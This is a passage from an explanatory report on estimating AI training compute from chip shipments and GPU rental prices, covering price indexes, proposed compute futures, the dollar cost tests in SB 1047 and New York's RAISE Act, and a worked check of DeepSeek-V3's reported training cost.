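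Companies' own counts are a better test. Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, but he was counting the two silicon dies in each Blackwell chip separately, so the Blackwell figure was 3 million chips. An outsider who missed this would have doubled the number. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, so its total was only about 2% too low, but its Blackwell count was 15% too low.

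Estimates can be much less accurate when a company discloses less about its revenue. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated, mainly from information about Amazon's data centres, that the company had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon announced a figure of 1.4 million. The estimate was about 1.8 times the announced figure, a larger error than Epoch AI's published intervals would normally allow, since most of them span a factor of about two from bottom to top.

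Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into H100 equivalents according to their 8-bit speed, and a GB300 counts as about 2.5. If every GPU in the October 2026 quarter had been a GB300, Nvidia would have sold between 4.3 and 5.4 million H100 equivalents, assuming a 20% share for networking. The total for all the makers that Epoch AI tracked was just over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

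A GB300 performs about 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, assuming 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and a utilisation of 0.35. A run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, would take about 14,700 of them, less than 1% of one quarter's sales at either $40,000 or $50,000 per chip. Enough chips therefore exist for many developers to cross the threshold, whichever price is used. The price matters more for estimating how many chips one developer bought from what it spent, but Nvidia's accounts don't break sales down by developer.

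Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honour prices already agreed with customers, but plans new prices for its next financial year, which begins in early 2027. Nvidia has not disclosed how large the changes will be or which products they will affect. An analyst who uses a 2026 price for 2027 purchases could overestimate how many chips a developer's money bought.

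## Hourly rental prices of AI chips

Nvidia does not publish prices for its data-centre chips, but many companies that rent them out publish hourly rates for customers who sign up online. Some provide these rates in a form that software can collect every hour. Rental prices are therefore the easiest AI computing prices to find in 2026, and the formula for training compute requires an hourly rental price. However, most published rates are for short rentals, while the developers of the largest models mostly own their chips or sign long private contracts.

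### What an hour of an H100 costs

Three kinds of company rent out GPUs. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google, and offer GPUs alongside many other services. Neoclouds are smaller companies that specialise in AI chips. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai list machines that belong to many owners.

The table shows 2026 rental prices for one chip, Nvidia's H100. The July figures come from *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), a compilation by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, and the March figures come from the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

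| Kind of price | Date | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rates on marketplaces and small clouds | July | 1.38–1.49 |
| One-year contracts, middle half of the market | March | 2.00–2.70 |
| SemiAnalysis's composite index | March | 2.80 |
| Google's list price, machine with eight GPUs | July | 11.06 |
| Highest on-demand rates at hyperscalers | July | 11.68–12.29 |

The highest rate is almost nine times the lowest, so the estimated compute of a $50 million training run can be well above or well below the EU threshold, depending on the rate used. Much of this gap comes from differences in what customers are buying. Google's machine contains eight GPUs and comes with access to Google's other cloud services, whereas a marketplace listing may be a single GPU in a stranger's server. A large training run needs thousands of GPUs with fast connections between them, so a developer can't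 replace a cluster with thousands of cheap single listings.

The length of the rental matters too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the market into three parts. Short-term rentals last less than three months and include on-demand rentals, which a customer can start and stop at will. Mid-term contracts run from three months to about three years, and customers usually negotiate them privately. Contracts of four or five years go mainly to AI labs, which reserve whole clusters.

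Those clusters often draw 50 or 100 megawatts, enough to power roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. At the speed and utilisation assumed in the earlier GB300 calculation, 24,000 of them would reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 55 days. The customers most likely to cross a threshold therefore tend to use the contracts whose prices are least visible.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a cluster's rental price from an announced deal. SemiAnalysis does this for large contracts by calculating an implied rate per GPU-hour. In a hypothetical deal, a lab agrees to pay $3 billion to rent 24,000 GPUs for five years (43,800 hours), which comes to about 1.05 billion GPU-hours at $2.85 each. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the announced numbers, and the announced value may also cover storage, other processors or options that the lab never uses.

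### Who collects the prices

Silicon Data, a New York start-up, has the index closest to being used in a regulated market. Its founder, Carmen Li, used to work with data at Bloomberg. Li argued that smaller AI companies pay more to raise money because they can't predict their computing costs, according to *A Price Index Could Clarify Opaque GPU Rental Costs for AI*, an article from the day the index launched that Şırnak University reposted.

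Silicon Data launched a daily H100 price index in May 2025 on Bloomberg's terminals, a paid service (Silicon Data, 2025). The index uses 3.5 million prices from rental platforms and standardises them across the many configurations in which companies offer the H100. According to AIM Research's *Silicon Data’s Pitch to Make AI Costs Predictable*, the prices come from hyperscalers, neoclouds and private providers. Silicon Data has since added indexes for the older A100 and the newer B200.

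Two trading firms, DRW and Jump Trading, led Silicon Data's $4.7 million seed round. Neudata's catalogue entry *Silicon Data* lists hedge funds, asset managers and institutional investors as the company's customers. DRW and Jump could trade futures that settle on Silicon Data's index, so other traders have a reason to ask how the company keeps its investors out of the calculation.

SemiAnalysis publishes two different H100 series. Its composite index is an hourly weighted average of rates from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces. Each provider contributes at most one price an hour, and hyperscalers get more weight than the others, though SemiAnalysis doesn't publish the weights. It rejects implausible jumps in a provider's price and replaces missing prices with the last accepted one for a limited time. For the H100 only, it also includes results from its surveys of contract prices.

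The other series covers only one-year contracts. Each month SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers, and reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It checks the answers against transactions, including a few it arranges itself. Customers typically pay 25% of a one-year contract in advance.

Anyone can see the H100 composite, the one-year range and a history of both going back to 2023. Only paying clients can see prices for other contract lengths and most other chips. Like Silicon Data, SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the market, because it also helps AI labs find GPUs to rent.

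Ornn publishes a Compute Price Index, which Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), a large US exchange operator, plans to use for its own futures. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, describes Ornn as the operator of a GPU marketplace. A marketplace operator can see the prices its customers pay, which is an advantage over collecting posted rates, but it can't see deals made elsewhere.

CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), still a draft, has the most detailed public method. It names all 15 providers whose on-demand rates it would use, including Lambda, Nebius and Vast.ai, and leaves out hyperscalers. Quotes have equal weight, but no provider can count for more than 25% of the total. The method drops a provider whose average rate changes by more than 33% from one calculation to the next or differs from the median by more than 60%. An outsider with access to the same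 feeds could reproduce the index, which isn't possible for the SemiAnalysis composite.

### Differences that come from the method

Even if every company collected identical prices, the indexes would differ. In an invented example, four neoclouds charge $2.00, $2.20, $2.40 and $3.00 for an hour of an H100, and a hyperscaler posts $11.00. The neoclouds then all raise their rates by 40%, while the hyperscaler's rate stays the same. The table shows the results of applying three methods to these prices.

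| Method | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoclouds only, equal weights | $2.40 | $3.36 | +40% |
| All five, equal weights | $4.12 | $4.89 | +19% |
| All five, hyperscaler has 40% of the weight | $5.84 | $6.42 | +10% |

The choice of providers and weights changes both the level and the trend. CF Benchmarks' rules would exclude the hyperscaler on two grounds, one of which is that its $11.00 price is far more than 60% above the median. SemiAnalysis's composite includes hyperscalers, but at $2.80 it can't give much weight to rates like Google's $11.06. SemiAnalysis says it prefers sources with changing prices to those with static list prices, so it may be using the hyperscalers' cheaper rates, such as those for spare capacity.

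SemiAnalysis's two H100 series show how much the price depends on the kind of rental. The one-year figures are the midpoints of the published ranges.

| Period | Composite index | One-year contract | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.98 | 2.2 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.00 | 2.0 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.70 | 1.7 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.78 | 1.6 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.35 | 1.2 |

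From October 2025 to March 2026, the price of a one-year contract rose by 38%, while the composite fell by 1%. GPUs were getting scarce over this period, and by February SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out.

SemiAnalysis's account of how providers set on-demand rates explains much of the difference. A provider picks a fixed rate and changes it only occasionally. When demand rises, the provider first has fewer idle machines, and it raises the rate only once it is confident that customers will keep renting. Its posted rate therefore stays flat for long periods and then jumps. This resembles Intel's static pricing, except that a cloud company can run out of machines at the posted price. An index built from such rates may then show a price at which no machines are available.

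The flat composite is still a little surprising, because SemiAnalysis includes its survey data in the H100 version. Either the survey has a small weight or falling rates elsewhere offset the rise in contract prices, but the published method doesn't show which.

Silicon Data launched its GPU Forward Curve in April 2026 to derive longer-term rates from on-demand ones. According to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026), the curve estimates the cost of reserving a GPU for a given term and the on-demand rate that the market expects later. In a simplified version of the second calculation, if a six-month reservation costs $2.40 an hour and a one-year reservation costs $2.60, the implied rate for the second six months is 2 × $2.60 − $2.40 = $2.80 an hour.

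Silicon Data found that long contracts weren't always cheaper than on-demand rentals, because some customers pay extra to be sure of getting GPUs. SemiAnalysis's data are broadly consistent with this. Its prices for one-year contracts went as high as $2.70 in March 2026, while its on-demand prices started at $2.20 in January, the last month before on-demand GPUs sold out.

A rental index for one chip also leaves out improvements from newer chips. SemiAnalysis recently put the B200 at $3.68 an hour and the H100 at $2.82. The B200 costs 30% more but is more than twice as fast with 16-bit numbers, so it performs at least 50% more operations per dollar.

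### The official index for cloud computing

The US Producer Price Index (PPI) includes cloud computing, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has studied how to adjust that part for quality. The bureau's *PPI Research* lists a 2023 article, *Exploring Quality Adjustment in PPI Cloud Computing*, alongside Adams and Sawyer's work on microprocessors. Static pricing can affect both cloud computing and microprocessors. For example, a cloud company can leave an old machine's rate unchanged for years while introducing faster machines at similar rates.

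BLS has advantages over the commercial providers, since it publishes its indexes free and no trading firm owns a share of it. But its cloud index would be of limited use for checking a training run, because it covers cloud computing in general, not just GPU rental.

As with the microprocessor index, an outsider could use it only to update a known dollar price. SemiAnalysis's figures show that the error can be large when the index follows a different kind of rental. A one-year H100 contract cost about $2.98 an hour in late 2023, and the composite fell by 58% between then and March 2026. Applying that fall to the contract price gives $1.26. The actual contract price was $2.35, so the estimate of compute would be almost twice the true amount. An index of cloud computing in general could easily track GPU contract prices less closely than the composite does.

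### The planned futures market

A futures contract sets a price now for a trade that the two sides settle later. CME Group, which operates the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, announced in May 2026 that it would launch futures on GPU rents. In August, it said it planned to start trading two contracts on 5 October, one for the H100 and one for the B200 (CME Group, 2026). Each would represent a month's rent for that kind of GPU and would settle on Silicon Data's index.

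Suppose a start-up expects to rent an H100 for a month next year and buys a contract at $2.50 an hour. A month has about 730 hours, so if the index averages $3.00, the contract pays 50 cents × 730, or $365. This covers the increase in the start-up's own rent if that has also risen by 50 cents an hour.

The hedge fails if the rent and the index move differently. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the one-year H100 price rose by 65 cents an hour, or about $475 a month. A contract settled on SemiAnalysis's composite would have lost about $29 over the same period. Silicon Data's index may have moved more than the composite, but CME Group (2026) describes Silicon Data's indexes as benchmarks for on-demand rates, so they could also fail to track one-year prices.

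ICE has chosen a different benchmark, Ornn's index, and Chmiel (2026) reports in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* that a third company, Architect, is developing a contract on yet another. If all these contracts launch, the same chip could have several official-looking prices on the same day.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, has not let any of the exchanges' contracts start trading. In August it asked for public comments and set out its concerns in *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). GPU rental prices are set mainly in private deals between two companies, and the CFTC believes these deals account for most of the market's value. Prices differ widely between providers, regions and types of contract, and a few large sellers may be able to influence them. The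 CFTC isn't yet convinced that computing is uniform enough to trade like other commodities.

Under guidance from the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a cash-settled futures contract needs a price that is reliable, publicly available and timely, and that comes from a market with enough trading. An outsider checking a training run needs a price with similar qualities. The CFTC asked whether any existing series of GPU rental prices qualifies, and what it should do if none does.

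It also pointed out that some published series depend on rates that the cloud companies themselves set. In the invented example above, the hyperscaler has 40% of the weight. If it raised its posted rate by $1, the index would rise by 40 cents, and each contract would be worth $292 more. A hyperscaler that had bought 10,000 contracts would gain about $2.9 million, and it would lose little business if few of its customers paid the posted rate.

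Good rules can limit this kind of manipulation without eliminating it. Under CF Benchmarks' draft, a provider could raise its rates in steps of less than 33% until they were 60% above the median. If the provider had the maximum weight of 25% and all other rates stayed the same, the increase would raise the index by about 15%.

CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, disputed the need for a long review, arguing that the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, 2026). On 21 September the CFTC extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues (金融界, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*, 2026). By the end of October it had received more than 100 responses to its request (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026).

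In November the Financial Times reported a further delay of at least 60 days for compute futures, so trading would start in early 2027 at the earliest. 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, a Taiwanese summary of that story, adds that the CFTC had not announced the decision and wanted more meetings with the companies that compile the indexes.

### What futures prices would tell an outsider

A futures market would improve the public evidence in some ways. Exchanges have to explain to the CFTC what a contract covers and how they calculate the final price, so index companies would probably have to disclose more about their methods. Traders would also have a financial reason to look for errors in the indexes. Futures prices for later months would provide a public forecast of rents, which would help legislators estimate how soon a fixed threshold will become cheap to reach.

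The effect on posted rates is harder to predict. The CFTC asked whether futures would change what cloud companies publish. A company that knows its posted rates determine the value of futures contracts might update those rates more carefully or stop publishing them, as Intel and TSMC stopped supplying data to industry surveys.

A futures price would still not show what a large developer paid. CME's planned contracts cover only the H100 and B200, not Google's TPUs or the GB300s that AI labs are now installing in their largest clusters. Long contracts also keep their original price. A lab that signed a one-year deal in October 2025 at $1.70 an hour would still be paying $1.70 in March 2026, when new contracts cost $2.35. An analyst who divided the lab's spending by the March price would underestimate its chip-hours by 28%. To choose the right price, the analyst would need to know when the lab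 signed, which labs often don't announce.

For a developer that owns its chips, the rental price can be further from the actual cost. SemiAnalysis estimates that the largest cloud companies paid about $23,750 per GPU for H100 servers. At that price, the server costs about 54 cents per GPU-hour over five years of continuous use, or about 68 cents over four. Electricity, buildings, networking and staff add to that, and idle time raises the cost of each hour of use. Even if these doubled the cost to between $1.08 and $1.36, it would be roughly half of the $2.35 an hour that a customer paid for a one-year contract in March 2026.

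## Converting between dollars and training compute: SB 1047, the RAISE Act and DeepSeek-V3

Most legal compute thresholds are based only on the number of operations, but the legislatures of California and New York both passed bills that also require a model's training compute to have cost more than a stated sum. A developer has to convert operations into dollars to apply this cost test, while an outsider who knows only a reported training budget has to convert dollars into operations. Both need an hourly chip price, and published prices differ widely.

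### The cost test in SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of "covered models" to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down. An early version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, had no cost test. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform about as well as such a model on common benchmarks.

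The final text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), replaced the benchmark condition with a cost condition. A covered model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that compute had to cost more than $100 million at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". Because a model had to meet both conditions, the cost test could only remove models from the bill's scope.

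The legal cost did not depend on what the developer had paid. Two developers that used the same chips for the same number of hours, starting in the same month, would have had the same one, even if one developer owned its chips and the other rented them. Each developer would have calculated the cost itself, and its assessment only had to be reasonable. The bill named no price index and did not specify whether the average should include long contracts and discounts or only posted rates.

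A similar rule applied to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the new version if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The cost test would have had no practical effect at first. At the speed and utilisation assumed below, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 24 million H100-hours, which cost more than $10 million at any price above 42 cents an hour. The test could have mattered from 2027, when a state agency would have gained the power to change the number of operations.

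### New York's cost test

New York's RAISE Act began with similar wording. The first print, New York State Senate's *S. 6953*, defined "compute cost" as the cost of compute used in "training a model" at average US cloud prices. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), instead counted only the final training run and required average *published* market prices.

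Counting only the final run lowered the cost by excluding failed runs and earlier experiments. The word "published" probably raised it, because advertised rates are usually higher than the prices large customers negotiate. A developer could have argued that a published index of actual transactions also qualified, which would have given a different cost. In mid-October 2026, an index of H100 transactions at neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

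The passed version of the RAISE Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A smaller model trained on a frontier model's outputs, a method called knowledge distillation, also counted if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million, however few operations it used. The main duties applied only to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models.

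Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment making those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the old article. The law now defines a frontier model as California's SB 53 does, by computing operations rather than cost. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed the dollar condition and the rule on distillation. The heavier duties now depend on the same $500 million revenue threshold as in California.

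### Reasons for and against a cost test

Supporters of SB 1047 presented the cost test as protection for small companies. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* told start-ups that the bill would apply only to models costing more than $100 million, so the vast majority of them would have few or no new duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) made the same argument. It also stressed that officials could not lower the $100 million figure, because only the legislature could change it.

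A cost test also addresses a weakness of fixed compute thresholds, which apply to smaller and smaller developers as chips improve. If 10^26 operations cost $217 million today and the price falls by 33% a year, in line with Epoch AI's trend for AI chips, they will cost less than $100 million in about two years. From then on, only the cost test would determine which models the law covers. Because $100 million would buy 49% more operations each year, five years later a model could use about 7 × 10^26 operations without being covered.

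That is desirable if the threshold is meant to spare small companies. But if 10^26 operations are enough to make a dangerous model, the danger remains when the compute becomes cheaper. The Assembly committee wrote that the legislature might have to change the cost threshold if models of that size proved capable of critical harm at a cost below $100 million.

SB 1047 would have raised its $100 million limit each year in line with California's consumer price index, which does not track the price of computing. With 3% inflation, the limit would have risen to $103 million after one year, while Epoch AI's trend implies that $100 million would by then buy nearly 50% more compute.

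A cost condition can also exclude cheaply distilled models. A commenter on Zvi's *RTFB The RAISE Act*, a close reading of New York's bill, imagined a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models and whose intern then distilled a frontier model for a couple of hundred dollars. The passed text would not have covered this fund, because a distilled model had to cost more than $5 million to qualify and only spending on frontier models counted towards the $100 million total.

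New York dropped its cost test mainly to match California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the change as a way to make compliance easier for developers subject to both states' laws. A revenue test is also easier to check, because companies already calculate their revenue for tax and accounting, while there is no official average price for cloud compute. A developer with a model near the $100 million limit would have had a reason to choose a low price, and a regulator would have had to show that the choice was unreasonable.

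The two tests do not cover the same companies. A new laboratory with no revenue could raise $2 billion and spend half of it on one training run. The original New York law would have treated it as a large developer, but under the amended law it has only the lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about its model and reporting serious safety incidents. The original law would not have covered a company with $1 billion in revenue that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations for $90 million, but the amended law gives that company the full set of duties.

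### What 10^26 operations cost

To apply the cost test, a developer reverses the conversion formula. At a price of p dollars per chip-hour, F operations cost

C = p × F / (3600 × P × u)

An H100 has a peak P of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so at a utilisation u of 35%, 10^26 operations take about 79 million chip-hours. This costs $100 million at $1.26 per chip-hour.

The table shows the cost at several 2026 prices. The contract price comes from SemiAnalysis, the July prices from IntuitionLabs, and the October transaction and advertised prices from EconoTimes. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the price of Amazon's Capacity Blocks, which customers book and pay for in advance. The owner's cost is the low end of the earlier estimate for a large cloud company.

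| Kind of price | Dollars per H100-hour | Cost at 35% utilisation | Cost at 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost to an owner | 1.08 | $86 million | $50 million |
| Cheapest marketplace rate, July | 1.38 | $110 million | $64 million |
| One-year contract, March | 2.35 | $187 million | $109 million |
| Neocloud transactions, October | 2.74 | $217 million | $127 million |
| Median advertised rate, October | 3.53 | $280 million | $163 million |
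| Amazon Capacity Blocks, October | 5.97 | $474 million | $276 million |
| Google's list price, July | 11.06 | $878 million | $512 million |

The cost ranges from $50 million to $878 million, but whether the run would have met SB 1047's cost test is less uncertain. The bill used an average market price, which rules out both an owner's private costs and the cheapest marketplace listing. Prices that could reasonably count as an average in 2026 range from about $2.35 to $3.53. At any of these prices and either utilisation, a run on H100s would have cost more than $100 million and met the test.

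A year earlier, the choice of price could have decided whether a run of 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million. In October 2025 SemiAnalysis put one-year contracts at $1.70 an hour and its composite index at $2.84. At 60% utilisation, the run cost $79 million at the contract price and $131 million at the composite. At 35%, it cost more than $100 million at either price. On H100s, a run of this size costs more than $100 million when the hourly price divided by utilisation is more than $3.60.

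The start date matters because the law used the prices in force when training began. Rents for Nvidia's B200 rose by 120% between January and the autumn of 2026, while H100 rents rose by 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The article cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used data from Ornn. A B200 run that would have cost $80 million at January prices would have cost $176 million in the autumn for the same number of operations. The Assembly committee had considered only the possibility that costs would fall.

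Estimates of the B200's rental price also differ by much more than the rise in rents can explain. SemiAnalysis recently put the price at $3.68 an hour, while EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" price of $9.52 for late November. If a B200 does twice the work of an H100, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 40 million B200-hours. That costs about $146 million at the lower price and $378 million at the higher one, both above $100 million. Per operation, the B200 is cheaper than an H100 at $2.74 an hour if the lower price is right, and more expensive if the higher one is.

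### What a reported cost reveals: DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its language model V3, which became famous for its apparently low cost. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made to comply with US export rules, with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a training cost of $5.576 million. This figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

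Nobody paid this sum, because DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. The calculation is much like the one in New York's original law, which multiplied the hours of the final run by a market rental price. The assumed price of $2 was reasonable, since it equals SemiAnalysis's midpoint for one-year H100 contracts in the last quarter of 2024.

Anyone who knows that the $5.576 million assumes $2 per GPU-hour can divide by that price and recover the exact number of hours. The table shows what an outsider who had seen only the total would have inferred at different prices. The 2026 prices are too late for a 2024 run, but they show the effect of choosing a poor price.

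| Price per hour | Inferred chip-hours | Compute at 35% utilisation | Compute at 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.38 (cheapest marketplace, 2026) | 4.04 million | 5.1 × 10^24 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| $2.00 (DeepSeek's assumption) | 2.79 million | 3.5 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| $2.74 (neocloud transactions, 2026) | 2.04 million | 2.6 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| $3.91 (composite index, late 2024) | 1.43 million | 1.8 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
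| $5.97 (Capacity Blocks, 2026) | 0.93 million | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| $11.06 (Google's list price, 2026) | 0.50 million | 6.4 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 |

Every estimate is between the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models and its higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, an estimate would reach 10^25 only if the price were below 70 cents an hour. An outsider could therefore have used almost any published price to correctly place the model between the two thresholds.

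Under a threshold in dollars, the result would have depended on the price per GPU-hour, even for an insider who knew the exact number of hours. Suppose, for illustration, that V3 had been a distilled copy of a frontier model under New York's original law, which set a limit of $5 million for such models. V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours cost $5 million at $1.79 an hour. V3 would have exceeded the limit at DeepSeek's price of $2 and at the composite price of $3.91, which gives $10.9 million, but not at $1.38, which gives $3.8 million.

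### Checking the answer against the model's design

DeepSeek also published enough about V3's design to estimate its compute without any price. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

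Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* makes the same calculation and rounds the result to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The unrounded result is about 6% lower than the estimate based on $5.576 million at $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilisation.

Another check uses the speed of the training run. DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 2.66 million hours for the main part of training. The rest of the 2.788 million hours went on later stages. Each chip delivered between 385 and 432 trillion FLOP/s, so the total was 3.7 to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The lower speed leaves out the part of the attention calculation, the step that relates each token to the others, whose results the model never uses.

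*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tested its formulas on V3 and predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, 2.5 million GPU-hours and a cost of $2.9 million. The predicted hours are about 10% below the reported figure, but the predicted cost is about half. Most of that gap arises because the paper's figures imply a price of $1.16 per GPU-hour, compared with DeepSeek's $2. An outsider who used the lower price to convert DeepSeek's $5.576 million into compute would have estimated about 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP, almost twice the estimate from the design.

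Epoch AI attributes DeepSeek-V3's quality to better algorithms. Some people doubted that so little compute could produce such a good model, but Epoch AI finds no evidence that DeepSeek under-reported the cost. It considers the run surprisingly expensive for a model with this design, because the chips spent so much time exchanging data.

Utilisation figures can cause a separate mistake. For the same training run, DeepSeek measured utilisation at 39% to 44% of the chip's 16-bit peak, while Epoch AI calculates 23% because it uses the 8-bit peak of 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. An outsider who combined Epoch AI's peak speed with DeepSeek's 44% would get about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the estimate from the design. A published utilisation figure is therefore useful only with the peak speed used to calculate it.

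The compute and cost of training R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek later built on V3, are less certain. Epoch AI estimates that the main reinforcement learning stage generated about 2 trillion tokens and used 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million. It checked this cost against DeepSeek's prices for generated text. That many tokens would have cost customers $2.2 million at the original price of $1.10 per million, and about $600,000 at the discounted price. The estimate relies on a guess about how many questions DeepSeek used in each training step, and Epoch AI notes that it could be too high by a factor of two.

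SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the R1 paper left out the compute on purpose, because the figure would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than people thought. It gives no alternative estimate. R1 would have crossed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if Epoch AI's estimate is far too low. V3 used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so R1's extra training would have needed about 6.7 × 10^24 to reach the threshold, eleven times Epoch AI's estimate for the main stage.

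### How errors combine

The money method multiplies and divides its inputs, so an error in any of them changes the estimate by the same factor. Google's list price of $11.06 is eight times the cheapest marketplace rate of $1.38, so the table's estimates of DeepSeek-V3's compute at those two prices also differ by a factor of eight. If utilisation could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the range widens to a factor of 24, and if the reported spending is also uncertain by a factor of two, it widens to 48.

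This is the worst case, in which every input is wrong in the direction that makes the error larger. If the errors are independent, some of them will usually offset others. A common approximation expresses each range as the natural logarithm of its top divided by its bottom, and combines the widths like this:

w = √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)

The widths are 2.08 for price, 1.10 for utilisation and 0.69 for spending. The combined width is 2.45, or about a 12-fold range. The formula assumes that the three ranges are equally likely to contain the true value, and it fails if the errors are correlated. For example, a reporter might get both a large company's budget and its chip price from the same unreliable source.

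If the outsider knows the price was between $2.74 and $3.53, the combined range shrinks from a factor of about 12 to a factor of 3.8. Knowing the exact price would reduce it only to 3.7, because utilisation and spending would still be uncertain.

The table gives the ranges of spending on H100 time for which the compute estimate could fall on either side of a threshold. These ranges show which reported budgets are worth investigating.

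| Known price range | EU threshold, 10^25 | California and New York, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.38 to $11.06 | $9 million to $107 million | $92 million to $1.07 billion |
| $2.74 to $3.53 | $13 million to $48 million | $130 million to $480 million |

With the wide price range, a reported cost of $5.576 million is clearly below the EU threshold and a cost of $200 million is clearly above it. A budget of $60 million is uncertain with the wide range but clearly above the threshold with the narrow one. A commercial index is worth paying for only in cases like this. At $30 million the result is uncertain with either range, and the outsider would do better to look for the number of tokens or the length of the run.

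The table applies to H100s in 2026. A developer using cheaper compute would reach each threshold with less money, so an analyst would have to recalculate the table for Google's TPUs or for a run in another year.

### Spending by companies that own their chips

The largest developers often report capital spending, the money they pay for chips, servers and buildings, instead of the cost of a training run. Because the equipment lasts for years and is used for many jobs, an outsider can infer little about any one model from capital spending without also knowing how much of the equipment the developer used for it and for how long.

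Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, had spent more than $500 million on GPUs. They put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at another $944 million. They consider the $6 million headline figure a misleading measure of V3's development cost because it leaves out research, failed ideas and staff. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* also warns against using the cost of the final training run as a measure of development cost.

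These criticisms are compatible with Epoch AI's view that DeepSeek reported its cost honestly. The $5.576 million is the rental value of the final run, and the $1.6 billion is the price of everything DeepSeek could use. Legal thresholds set in operations correspond much more closely to the first figure. If an outsider treated the $500 million as spending on chip rental for V3 at $2 an hour, the formula would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold and almost 100 times the estimate from V3's design. Using $1.6 billion would give 10^27 FLOP, about 300 times the design estimate.

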